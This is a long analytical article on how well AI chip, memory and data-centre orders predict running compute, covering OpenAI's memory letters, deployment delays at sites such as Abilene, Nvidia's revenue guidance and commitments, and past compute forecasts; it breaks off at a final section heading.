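OpenAI's cutbacks in March 2026 offer a rough test of whether the letters had been holding memory prices up. It shut down its video app, Sora, and dropped a plan with Oracle to expand the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts. If the letters had been supporting prices, prices should have fallen afterward. The Telegraph reported that they did, but PC Gamer's *Report claims OpenAI spending cuts have 'hit' memory prices* checked several products and found mixed results. One 32-gigabyte kit cost $370, down from $410 in December, while another moved between about $515 and $657 with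 no clear trend. Contract prices, which matter more to large buyers, kept rising, and TrendForce projected that their second-quarter increase would be the steepest in a decade, according to Fortune (2026).

The test is imperfect, because other buyers might have kept buying out of fear long after the original reason was gone. But its result is hard to reconcile with the view that OpenAI's letters were the main cause.

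A small change in demand can still move memory prices a lot. In late 2026 TrendForce estimated that the year's DRAM supply was only 1–2% below demand, according to Playtech's *Sam Altman negociază cu Samsung pentru mai multe cipuri de memorie*. That is roughly 22,000 to 45,000 wafers a month, based on the 2025 capacity figure. Even OpenAI's reported HBM4 order of 13,000 wafers a month is a noticeable part of such a gap. But many other companies' orders are too, and OpenAI's came after most of the price rise.

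### What had happened by November 2026

An analyst who took the letters at face value and assumed that all 10.8 million wafers a year would become HBM would have forecast enough memory for 48 million B300s a year, or about 120 million H100-equivalents. That is eight times all the AI compute that Epoch AI counted as sold worldwide when it launched its chip sales explorer. TSMC's entire packaging capacity at the end of 2025 was enough for only about 11 million B300s a year, so the forecast was implausible even if the order was real.

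Thirteen months after the signing, OpenAI had announced no purchase on anything like that scale. Altman returned to South Korea at the end of October 2026, met about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with Chey, but neither supplier announced a new memory agreement. Samsung had just said that its HBM for 2027 was sold out. SK Hynix said that its output through 2029 was effectively accounted for and that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. A month before Altman's visit, when OpenAI's head in Korea hinted at closer cooperation on chips, a spokesperson pointed to the 2025 letter.

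OpenAI was also short of memory, which a company with a large stockpile should not be. Its operating chief, Brad Lightcap, said "Right now, it's memory" when asked in March 2026 what was holding back AI infrastructure (Bloomberg, *OpenAI’s Lightcap Sees Memory Shortage as Bottleneck Risk for AI*, 2026). In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan because it could not meet demand. Companies have reasons to complain of shortages, but turning away paying customers loses revenue, so this is better evidence of a shortage than Lightcap's remark.

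OpenAI gets some of its memory inside the Nvidia accelerators it buys or rents, without a separate memory contract. By November 2026 Stargate was about halfway to its 10 gigawatts. Even if all of that half were running on GB200 boards, the boards' memory would have taken about 750,000 wafers in total, less than one month's supply at the agreement's target rate.

The denial theory could hold without a stockpile. If the letters frightened other buyers into a rush, they raised competitors' costs without OpenAI buying any extra wafers, which would avoid the expense that usually makes denial unprofitable. But the letters fixed no price, so OpenAI had to pay more as well. Its competitors responded to the shortage by signing long contracts, and Anthropic was among the companies negotiating with SK. Even if OpenAI meant to keep memory from its rivals, some of them ended up ahead of it in the queue.

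The evidence best fits a very optimistic forecast. OpenAI needed memory, gave its suppliers a huge demand figure at no cost to itself, and may have hoped that they would build capacity to meet it. The target was for about 2029, so it could still turn into orders, but that has become harder. Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity to five-year agreements that require substantial advance payments. OpenAI has raised about $11 billion in commitments towards an initial fundraising target of $30 billion, according to The Tribune's *Altman turns to Samsung, SK as AI expansion faces chip supply challenges*. SK Hynix says its output is accounted for through 2029, but that includes volumes still under negotiation, some of which may be OpenAI's.

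## How much of what is ordered ends up running?

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold accelerators equal to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to start running after sale, and about 12 million if they take six. So about 20% to 40% of the compute sold was not yet running.

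That gap doesn't require any stockpiling. The stock of sold compute roughly tripled in 2025, so much of it was always new. If the stock grows by a factor *g* each year and installation takes *t* years,

share running = *g*⁻ᵗ

If the stock triples each year (*g* = 3), a three-month wait leaves 24% of the compute idle and a six-month wait leaves 42%. If the stock grew by 20% a year, a three-month wait would leave less than 5% idle.

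The wait also varies between companies. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install hardware and start earning money from it, and by late 2025 it was doing so "within weeks". Nvidia can record a sale when it ships to a server maker, so a forecast that starts from Nvidia's revenue also has to add the time the server maker needs.

### Why the last part to arrive sets the date

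In *Counting Real AI Capacity*, Bajarin (2026) counts fourteen steps between ordering a GPU and charging a customer to use it. The site needs a building, transformers, a cooling system, a network and a crew to test the racks, all at the same time. A site with GPUs, racks and a substation can still earn nothing because the cooling system has not passed its first fill, or because the only crew that can certify the racks is on another job.

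The opening date is the latest of the arrival dates, plus the time for testing. If the GPUs arrive in March, the transformers in May and the grid connection in October, and testing takes a month, the site opens in November. Getting the GPUs in January would only leave them idle for ten months instead of eight, but getting the grid connection a month sooner would move the opening to October.

Having many steps also makes a site less likely to finish by its announced date. If each of the fourteen steps had a 95% chance of finishing on time, and delays were independent, the whole site would have a 49% chance. Real delays often share a cause, such as a shortage of electricians, so the true chance is probably higher.

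Some of these steps take years. Turbines ordered in 2025 for on-site power may not arrive until 2028 to 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026). Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is so short of plumbers and electricians in west Texas that one of its infrastructure executives expected to have to build housing where construction workers would live for the two or three years a project takes.

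A rack of 72 B300s needs liquid cooling and up to 142 kilowatts of power, so an empty data hall may be unable to support it. Because servers make up most of a data centre's cost, a delay to the building or its power supply leaves the more expensive part idle.

Only some shortages delay a site. Bajarin points out that higher copper foil prices just make a circuit board more expensive, while a missing transformer keeps the site switched off.

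### Chips that waited for electricity

In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he had chips in inventory that he could not plug in. "I don't have warm shells to plug into", he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*. A warm shell is a finished building with power and cooling.

The best evidence on quantities comes from internal Amazon emails that Business Insider reviewed. According to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026), AWS expected to receive $5 billion of Nvidia racks in August 2026 before their sites were ready, and another $3 billion a month for the foreseeable future. Some sites had floor space but no spare power, so racks went into warehouses. At least one team had no clear way to move its racks into data centres.

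At the $43,000 per B300 used earlier, $3 billion buys about 70,000 GPUs, or slightly fewer because the rack's price also covers processors and networking. They would fill about 970 racks and draw up to 138 megawatts. To keep pace, Amazon would have to power up the equivalent of one and a third of the Abilene buildings described below every month. If each rack waited three months, the warehouses would hold about $9 billion of equipment at any time.

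IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* says the report does not establish that all the incoming racks are idle. Amazon defended keeping finished hardware near its destination as "best business practice". The quantities are also close to Amazon's published plans. Seventy thousand GPUs a month is 210,000 a quarter, and its agreement with Nvidia for 2 million more implies 250,000 a quarter. The early racks may be part of that order.

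In *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026), Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, estimates that $200–300 billion of chips across the industry are in storage or without power. He bases this on "construction in progress" in company accounts, which can also include unfinished buildings. The estimate equals five to eight months of Nvidia's total revenue at its October 2026 rate, so it is plausible only if chips typically wait about half a year or more before running. That wait is at least as long as in the slower of Epoch AI's two cases.

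The power shortage may get worse. Morgan Stanley expects American data-centre developers to be 32 gigawatts short through 2028, or 34% of what they need, according to Singh (2026) in *Explained*. The bank warned that the delays could also reduce demand for memory and other components.

### Sites that slipped, shrank or changed hands

The research firm Sightline Climate estimated in February 2026 that up to half of the data-centre projects due worldwide that year could be late. Up to 11 gigawatts of capacity showed no sign of being built, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, so those sites were unlikely to open before 2027.

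In April the satellite-analysis company SynMax estimated that about 40% of American data center sites due in 2026 were at risk of delays of more than three months. One was the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, where SynMax saw only six of ten plots cleared and building work on one. OpenAI and Oracle said their projects were on schedule.

The disagreement is partly about what the date refers to. Tom's Hardware gives late 2026 as the delivery date for the whole site. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), the developer gave that date only for handing over the first building to the tenant, who still has to install the equipment. Epoch AI expected the whole site to be complete in late 2028. The project could therefore be two years late or roughly on time, depending on which account is right.

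OpenAI's forecasts for two other sites look harder to meet. It had said that Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, could reach a combined 1.5 gigawatts by 2027. Epoch AI did not expect Milam County to reach its full 1.2 gigawatts until late 2028. Lordstown is mainly a server factory, and its data centre will probably have no more than 0.3 gigawatts.

Legal and political obstacles can stop a site that seems to be progressing. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* recorded extensive earthworks and some structural work at Stargate's New Mexico site, with completion projected for 2028. By October, state regulators had blocked a gas pipeline to the site, and Oracle had issued a force majeure notice, which protects a company from liability for events outside its control. The Week's *Data centers* also reports that Google halted work on two sites in Finland after local opposition led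 to an environmental review. Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term.

#### The Abilene expansion

The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported on 7 March that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to add more, after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) reported that on 9 March Oracle called recent reports about the site "false and incorrect".

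Oracle said in its statement that two buildings were running, that the rest were on track, and that it had finished leasing another 4.5 gigawatts for OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion* (2026) notes that none of this addressed the expansion. OpenAI confirmed that month that it had dropped the plan. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, who wrote that the company had considered expanding but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". Katti did not mention financing in the quoted passage, so the financing part of the story depends on Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

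Microsoft took over the expansion three weeks after Bloomberg's report. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* gives expected opening dates of September and November 2027 for its two buildings, based on a regulatory filing, with 672 megawatts of IT power (what the computing equipment draws, without cooling) and compute equal to about 1.5 million H100s. A forecaster in March therefore needed to take that capacity out of OpenAI's total but keep it in the world total.

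### Britain's queue for the grid

Developers also over-order electricity. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, reports in *Curate* (2026) that contracts for new grid connections rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025. About 73 gigawatts of this was for some 315 data centres, while the whole country's peak demand is 45 gigawatts. At Abilene's ratio of compute to power, 73 gigawatts would run about 60 million H100-equivalents, three times all the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

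Ofgem values the data centres in the queue at £693 billion, or 23% of Britain's GDP in 2025, so most of them are unlikely to be built. Developers join because a place costs little and lets them build without obliging them to. Land is worth much more once it has planning permission and a grid connection, so a developer can hold many sites and profit by selling one or two. Owners of at least 9 gigawatts in the transmission queue first applied to connect batteries, then switched to data centres.

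In July 2026 Ofgem proposed that developers asking for a connection of more than 40 megawatts should put up security of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt when they accept an offer. They would get the money back once the site was connected and lose it if they gave up. They would also have to show at set stages that they had a credible customer, the necessary finance and orders for the electrical equipment that takes longest to deliver.

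For a developer holding ten 100-megawatt sites and expecting to build one, abandoning the other nine would cost between £214 million and £641 million. The lower figure is more than a fifth of the £950 million it would cost to build the one site at Ofgem's average. This cost resembles a non-refundable deposit on a component order, and it should make the grid queue a better guide to future compute. Ofgem planned to decide on the rule later in 2026. Until a rule like this takes effect, a grid request is more a statement of intent than a firm commitment.

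### How outsiders date a site

Large data centres are hard to hide because their heat has to go somewhere. Most AI sites have cooling units on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation nearby. Epoch AI looks for these in satellite images, then estimates the site's power from its cooling:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

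Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. An overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the servers. For seven cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha, its model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity, almost exactly what a permit implied.

Epoch AI estimates a site's compute by dividing its IT power by the power each accelerator needs, including its share of the server and network. If Epoch doesn't know which chips a site contains, it assumes the owner installed what it had bought a quarter earlier. This makes the compute figures unsuitable for testing how long chips wait to be installed, because the method already assumes a delay of one quarter.

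Permits provide details that images cannot. American developers normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators or gas turbines, and the applications often list the equipment and include blueprints. Cleanview records that Crusoe, Abilene's developer, ordered its first gas turbines in December 2024, applied for a permit in January 2025 and finished 360 megawatts of generation in January 2026, so anyone who found the application had a year's notice.

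Six estimates of total power for one Abilene building ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. It says its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. Its worst mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. It once calculated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external cooling, so Epoch AI cannot use its cooling model to estimate their power.

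Epoch AI normally estimates that a data center will open 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. At Abilene it had better evidence, including parked cars. The table compares its dates, from *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, with dates from companies and filings.

| Abilene buildings | Date from a company or filing | Epoch AI's date for operation |
|---|---|---|
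| 1 | Crusoe announced a first phase, planned as buildings 1 and 2, as live on 30 September 2025 | About 26 September 2025 |
| 2 | Same announcement | About 24 December 2025 |
| 3 and 4 | Filing gave building 4 a completion date no later than 24 March 2026 | About 23 May 2026 |
| 5 and 6 | Oracle said on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered them | By 10 September 2026 |
| 7 and 8 | Due by the end of 2026 | About 1 November 2026, not confirmed |

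Building 2 started about three months after an announcement that seemed to include it, and building 4 about two months after the date in the filing. These are modest delays for a site this size. But Abilene is the most advanced Stargate site, so it probably gives too favourable a picture of the others.

The dates also depend partly on the owner's statements. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in satellite images from March 2026, and in mid-April Epoch AI counted them as running. Oracle then said that only 200 megawatts of IT power was operational, enough for the first two buildings. Epoch AI moved the opening of buildings 3 and 4 from 1 April to late May, and of buildings 7 and 8 from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. For a few weeks, its estimate of Abilene's running compute had been twice the true figure. Satellite images are more reliable for showing that a site cannot yet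 be running than for dating when a finished building starts work.

Other firms do similar work. SemiAnalysis sells a satellite-based model to companies. SynMax measures delays against the date in a company's earnings guidance or an industry tracker. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* warns that companies quietly move their dates, so SynMax records both the original target and the current one. Otherwise, a project that has slipped by a year can appear to be on time.

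By late 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 96 AI data centres with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. It estimates that they hold about 46% of the world's running AI compute, with a range of 30–79%, so counting only the sites that outsiders have found would miss about half.

A running site also does less AI work than its capacity suggests. Nvidia says that only 60–70% of the electricity a data centre uses goes into AI work, according to TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*. About 20% goes on cooling and on converting and distributing power, and another 10% on failures, restarts and badly configured racks. An analyst who starts from IT power has already excluded most of the 20%, and needs to subtract only the remaining losses.

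### Delayed or held on purpose?

A rack may sit in a warehouse because its building has no power or because its owner wants to stockpile it, and Amazon's stock probably reflects both. Amazon faces a power shortage, but it also chose to accept racks before its sites were ready. Previously it usually took ownership when racks reached the data centre. Ekonomim's *Amazon milyarlarca dolarlık yapay zeka sistemini aldı ancak çalıştıramıyor* links the change to Amazon's wish to secure scarce racks ahead of its rivals, which is different from buying racks mainly to keep rivals from having them.

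Amazon has strong reasons to run the racks as soon as it can. AWS had $496 billion of contracts still to fulfil in mid-2026, and its revenue was growing 37% a year. Over the twelve months to September, Amazon's spending exceeded the cash its business generated by $42.4 billion. Leaving accelerators idle on purpose would give up rent from waiting customers while Amazon is short of cash.

The records that forecasters normally use don't show whether Amazon is storing racks because it is waiting for a transformer or because it wants a reserve. Nvidia reports the same sale in both cases, and a satellite image of a warehouse doesn't show what is inside. The difference should appear once a site has power. At Abilene, the first racks arrived in June 2025 and the first building was fully running by late September. If Amazon's racks were still in storage much more than three months after its sites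 got power, a shortage of electricity would no longer explain the wait.

Even then, an outsider would need to know how long each rack had been in storage. With $3 billion of new equipment arriving every month, a warehouse can stay full even if each rack leaves after a few weeks.

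## How far ahead have orders predicted compute?

Compute is sold about three to six months before it starts running, so forecasting further ahead requires predicting sales. The accuracy of those predictions has depended on how far ahead they were made.

Past forecasts are easiest to judge in dollars, because Nvidia reports its exact revenue. World compute can only be estimated, even after the fact, and Epoch AI's ranges are wide enough that it may be impossible to show that a compute forecast was accurate to better than 20%.

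### One or two quarters

Nvidia forecasts each quarter's revenue about two months before the quarter ends. When it does, TSMC should already have started packaging most of the chips that Nvidia will sell that quarter. The table compares four recent forecasts with actual revenue, in billions of dollars.

| Quarter ending | Forecast | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 54.0 | 57.0 | +5.6% |
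| January 2026 | 65.0 | 68.1 | +4.8% |
| April 2026 | 78.0 | 81.6 | +4.6% |
| October 2026 | 108.0 | 115.8 | +7.3% |

Nvidia gave a margin of 2% either way for both October quarters, and both results were well above that range. Nvidia has a reason to forecast low, since investors punish a miss. Adding 5.5% to each forecast would have brought all four within 2% of the result, but that figure is fitted to results already known. The same adjustment would raise its $130 billion forecast for the quarter to January 2027 to about $137 billion.

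Parts on order are a poorer guide, even over two quarters. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports that the company had $92 billion of supply commitments in July 2026 that were due by the end of January 2027. Its cost of sales was about $29 billion in the first of those two quarters, and its forecast implies about $37 billion in the second. Using the $92 billion to predict the cost of sales over both quarters would have given an estimate almost 40% too high. Some of the parts were presumably for chips that Nvidia will sell later, since it was also building up stock for the launch of its Rubin generation.

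### One year: Nvidia's $500 billion

In October 2025, and again in November, Nvidia said it could see about $500 billion of revenue from Blackwell and Rubin. BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call* gives the period as early 2025 to the end of 2026. According to The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand*, Nvidia had already delivered $150 billion of that, which left $350 billion for the remaining 14 months.

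Nvidia's data-centre revenue over the first twelve of those months was about $334 billion. (This assumes data centres brought in 91% of its revenue in the quarter to January 2026, in line with the quarters on either side.) If sales in November and December 2026 match its forecast, they will add about $83 billion, for a total of roughly $416 billion, 19% more than the $350 billion. A small part of the total came from older chips, such as the Hopper GPUs that Nvidia sold to China.

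Fortune (2025) described the same $500 billion as spending over the next 14 months. On that reading, Nvidia would fall 17% short. Whether the statement was too cautious or too optimistic therefore depends on the start date, which many readers would not have checked. The first reading is almost certainly right, because it matches Nvidia's report of what it had already delivered. But Nvidia's data-centre division sold at most $136 billion between late January and late October 2025, so the $150 billion it reported delivering probably included some earlier sales.

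It makes sense that the figure was too low, because a supplier's bookings a year ahead leave out orders placed later for delivery in the same period. Even with a wait of 26 to 40 weeks, as B300 buyers faced in November 2026, a buyer can order in the spring and receive chips by December. Such bookings are therefore closer to a minimum than to a forecast, as long as demand keeps rising and customers don't cancel.

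### One year: what the hyperscalers said they would spend

At the start of 2025, Amazon planned to spend $100 billion over the year, Microsoft $80 billion, Google $75 billion and Meta $65 billion, according to *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Together they spent about $410 billion, 28% more than the $320 billion they had planned. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so its figure may cover a slightly different period.

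Forecasts for 2026 were also too low. On Nvidia's November 2025 call, Colette Kress said analysts expected the largest buyers to spend about $600 billion in 2026, over $200 billion more than they had expected at the start of 2025 (Alpha Spread). By October 2026, Goldman Sachs projected about $764 billion for five companies (Heffernan, *United States vs China*, 2026), and Nvidia had cited nearly $800 billion. The one-year forecast was therefore 21–25% too low, and the two-year forecast was about half the likely total. The groups of companies may differ slightly and the year isn't over, but the five companies spent $230 billion in the third quarter alone, 118% more than a year earlier (Understanding AI, *19 charts that explain the state of AI*, 2026).

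Some of the extra spending went to higher component prices instead of more compute. Microsoft attributed about 13% of one budget to these price increases. If that share applied to all five companies, their spending without the increases would be about $680 billion, compared with the $600 billion that analysts expected, and the forecast error would be less than half as large. So the 2026 spending forecasts probably predicted equipment purchases more accurately than total spending.

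These misses all come from a boom. In 2022, Nvidia's supply commitments were misleading in the opposite direction, peaking just before a year of flat revenue. An analyst who routinely adds 30% to first guidance would forecast far too high in the year the boom ends.

### One year: packaging in 2025

Packaging gives a more direct test, because it was the scarcest component when 2025 began. In April 2025, Dean wrote that TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by a factor of 1.6 a year through 2026, but he expected it to double instead. The midpoints of the estimates Epoch AI uses imply that capacity grew by a factor of 1.9 that year, so Dean's forecast was closer than TSMC's plan.

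Forecasting compute also requires knowing the computing power of the chips on each wafer. Using the earlier package counts and peak speeds, a wafer of Blackwells provides about 1.4 times as much compute as a wafer of H100s, before accounting for any failures. The table combines this increase with the growth in capacity.

| Source of the packaging figure | Growth in capacity, 2025 | Implied growth in new compute |
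|---|---|---|
| TSMC's plan | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Dean's expectation | 2.0× | 2.8× |
| Later estimates | 1.9× | 2.6× |
| Epoch AI's estimate from chip sales | | 2.7× |

The match is impressive for such simple arithmetic. It is also some evidence for the method, because most of the Epoch AI estimate comes from chip designers' revenue, while the packaging figures come from elsewhere. But the match is partly luck, because year-end capacity differs from a year's output and custom chips gain different amounts of compute per wafer.

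Dean's own forecast of new compute was lower, at 2.2 times. He assumed that harder manufacturing would offset part of the expansion, so he cut his doubling to 1.65 times. That adjustment was too cautious for 2025.

Packaging capacity may predict compute less well for 2026. Estimates for the end of the year imply growth of only about 1.4 times, below both TSMC's plan and Dean's expectation, and HBM had already replaced packaging as the bottleneck by late 2025.

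### A forecast from Nvidia's commitments

Nvidia's latest figures allow a forecast for its fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. The company expects revenue to grow 75% that year and a gross margin of 72–73%, according to Tom's Hardware. The steps are as follows, in billions of dollars:

- Fiscal 2027 revenue: 81.6 + 96.2 + 115.8 + 130 (forecast) = 423.7
- Fiscal 2028 revenue: 423.7 × 1.75 = 741
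- Cost of sales at a margin of 72–73%: 741 × 0.27 to 741 × 0.28 = 200 to 208

Nvidia has committed to $203 billion of components and capacity for the same year, almost exactly the cost that its revenue forecast implies.

Both numbers come from Nvidia's plan, so they aren't independent evidence for $741 billion. Kress described the earlier growth forecast of 70% as limited by supply (NVIDIA). If Nvidia bases its forecast on the parts it expects to get, then estimating the parts from the forecast just reverses Nvidia's own calculation. The agreement shows that the plan is consistent, but if customers cut their budgets next summer, both numbers will be wrong.

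The agreement is also recent. The table shows when Nvidia's commitments fell due, in billions of dollars, as reported in July and October 2026.

| Due in | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 | 92 | 69 |
| Fiscal 2028 | 87 | 203 |
| Fiscal 2029 | 88 | 92 |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | 12 | 26 |
| Total | 279 | 390 |

When Nvidia first forecast 70% growth in August, analysts expected revenue to grow 44% to about $570 billion, according to *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026). From the same starting point, Nvidia's forecast meant revenue of about $670 billion and a cost of sales around $185 billion. Nvidia had committed to less than half of that cost. Three months later, its commitments for fiscal 2028 had more than doubled, while its growth forecast had changed by only five percentage points. Most of the increase in commitments came from Nvidia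 putting more of its plan under contract.

Nvidia attributes the increase to multiyear memory agreements, but nearly all of it falls in fiscal 2028, so longer contracts explain this rise less well than they explain the earlier ones. Higher memory prices could still account for part of it.

Timing is another problem. A company's purchases and its cost of sales in a year are linked by its stock:

cost of sales ≈ stock at the start + purchases − stock at the end

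Nvidia has $69 billion of commitments due in the quarter to January 2027, against an implied cost of sales of about $37 billion. If it takes delivery of everything, up to $32 billion of parts would go into stock for use in fiscal 2028, on top of the $203 billion. The schedule doesn't show whether Nvidia needs to start that year with more stock or has bought more than its forecast requires.

#### Would the method have worked before?

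The same approach can be tested on earlier dates by adding inventory to supply commitments and comparing the sum with the cost of sales over the next four quarters. Figures are in billions of dollars, and the second row includes Nvidia's forecast for the final quarter.

| Date | Commitments plus inventory | Cost of sales, next four quarters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 70.1 | 90.8 | 77% |
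| January 2026 | 116.6 | about 111 | 105% |

At a gross margin of 75%, the October 2025 sum would have implied revenue of about $280 billion over the next year. Actual revenue was $362 billion, so the forecast was 23% too low. Three months later, the same method would have implied $466 billion for fiscal 2027, about 10% too high.

Simply extending Nvidia's recent revenue growth did better than the first of these. In October 2025 its revenue was growing 62% a year. Applying that rate to the previous four quarters' $187 billion gives $303 billion, which is 16% too low. The same method for January 2026, when growth was 73%, gives $374 billion, which is 12% too low and about as far off as the commitments were. Two dates don't settle which method is better, but they give little reason to think that total commitments predict revenue much more accurately than the recent trend.

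#### A check from the customers' side

Customers' budgets are a more independent test. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's sales in its latest quarter, about 26% of what the five companies spent in their own latest quarters. If hyperscalers keep the same 56% share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, they would have to buy about $385 billion of its products in fiscal 2028. That is 30% of the $1.3 trillion that Nvidia says analysts expect the five to spend in 2027, or 38% if they spend $1 trillion.

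So Nvidia's plan needs either the higher spending forecast or a larger share of customers' budgets. Smaller cloud companies could make up some of the difference. Nvidia's sales to them and to other businesses grew 195% in a year, compared with 71% for hyperscalers. But many of the smaller cloud companies depend on borrowed money or on renting computing capacity to the hyperscalers.

### Is AI compute doubling every seven months or every nine?

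A forecast from orders has to be more accurate than extrapolating the growth trend, and Epoch AI published two estimates of that trend in 2026. In January it reported that global AI computing capacity was doubling every 7 months, and in October that new capacity was doubling every 9 months. Most of the difference comes from the years each estimate covers, not from a sharp slowdown in growth.

Both figures measure the compute of chips sold each quarter, in H100-equivalents. For the January figure, Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since the start of 2022. Sales grew 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. For the October figure, Epoch AI looked at the period since 2024 and found growth of about 2.5 times a year. If sales grow by a factor *g* each year,

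doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

which gives 7 months for 3.3 and 9 months for 2.5.

The longer period includes 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived after the release of ChatGPT and new compute grew roughly sixfold, a doubling time of less than five months. Leaving 2023 out lowers the average growth rate, whatever happened in 2026.

Missing data probably also raised the January figure a little. Epoch AI's sales records for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start in 2024, so their chips enter the total all at once. Epoch AI thinks the effect is minimal because these companies made under 10% of chips in early 2024. But in its own table they account for about a quarter of the compute sold that quarter, though it has since cut its estimate for Amazon.

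Growth has clearly slowed since 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence that it has kept slowing since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Its data ended before Nvidia recorded any Rubin sales. Nvidia then sold nearly $20 billion of Rubin systems in the quarter to October 2026, so the next few updates should show whether the apparent slowdown since 2024 was only a lull.

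Growth in the total stock of compute has slowed too, from roughly 3x during 2025 to 2.6x in the year to mid-2026. Some of the slowdown was inevitable, because the 2023 surge started from a small base and the stock took time to adjust to slower sales growth.

Over one year, the choice between the two growth rates matters little compared with other errors. Starting from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, annual growth of 2.5 times gives 50 million a year later, and 3.3 times gives 66 million. After two years, the totals are 125 million and 218 million. After four years, the higher rate gives three times as much compute as the lower one.

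A forecast also depends on the date of its starting count. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, an August 2026 article by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, starts from about 20 million AI chips "today" and applies the nine-month doubling to reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. The 20 million is probably Epoch AI's count for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, which was more than half a year old when the article appeared. If so, doubling from the end of 2025 gives about 320 million by the end of 2028.

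### Two years and more: the AI 2027 forecast

The best public test at a longer range is Dean's *Compute Forecast*, written for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The forecast doesn't depend on the scenario's more dramatic events until 2027. It starts from the same components as the calculations above and assumes that packaging, HBM and wafer output will grow, and that compute per unit of chip area will grow by a factor of 1.35 a year.

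Dean forecast a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 10% below Epoch AI's current estimate of about 20 million. Earlier estimates were lower and made his forecast look too high. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported Epoch AI's total as just over 15 million in January 2026, and Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* cites a figure of 17.1 million from Stanford University's AI Index. The 20 million estimate is the better comparison because the early totals left out part of the last quarter's sales.

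| H100-equivalents, in millions | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 | about 6.9 |
| Net addition in 2025 | 9.5 | about 13 |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 | about 20 |

Two errors in Dean's forecast partly cancelled. He thought the world already had about a quarter more compute than Epoch AI's sales records show, and he underestimated what it would add by more than a quarter. Epoch AI's records leave out some older and smaller designers' chips, which may explain part of the first gap. The second error is more worrying for a forecaster, because an error in growth carries forward to later years, while an error in the starting point matters less over time.

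Dean's forecast for 2026 already looks too low. He expected a stock of 40 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI's January records put the stock at about 12.6 million in mid-2025, and growth of 2.6 times takes it to roughly 33 million by mid-2026. If new sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total will be a little over 50 million by the end of 2026, and his forecast will fall short by more than 20%. He expected 100 million by the end of 2027, while the same trend gives about 130 million.

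That is still a good result for a technology forecast. Accuracy to within an order of magnitude would have been a respectable target in a market growing almost threefold a year.

Dean's chip forecast was nearly right, but his electricity forecast was much too low. He expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts in 2025. The AI Index figure is 29.6 gigawatts, of which the chips account for only 11.8. Even if a fifth to two-fifths of the sold chips were not yet running, the data centres would have needed 18 to 24 gigawatts. A utility that planned around his forecast would have been short of power.

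Dean also misjudged which component would run short. He considered wafers very unlikely to limit AI chips over the next three years and expected them to slow growth only after 2027. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues already called 3-nanometre wafers the scarcest component. A forecast of total compute may stay accurate for a year or so despite this kind of mistake, while AI companies can outbid phone makers for wafers. That becomes harder once AI companies have taken most of the wafers that phone makers are willing to give up.

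### Why orders say little beyond two years

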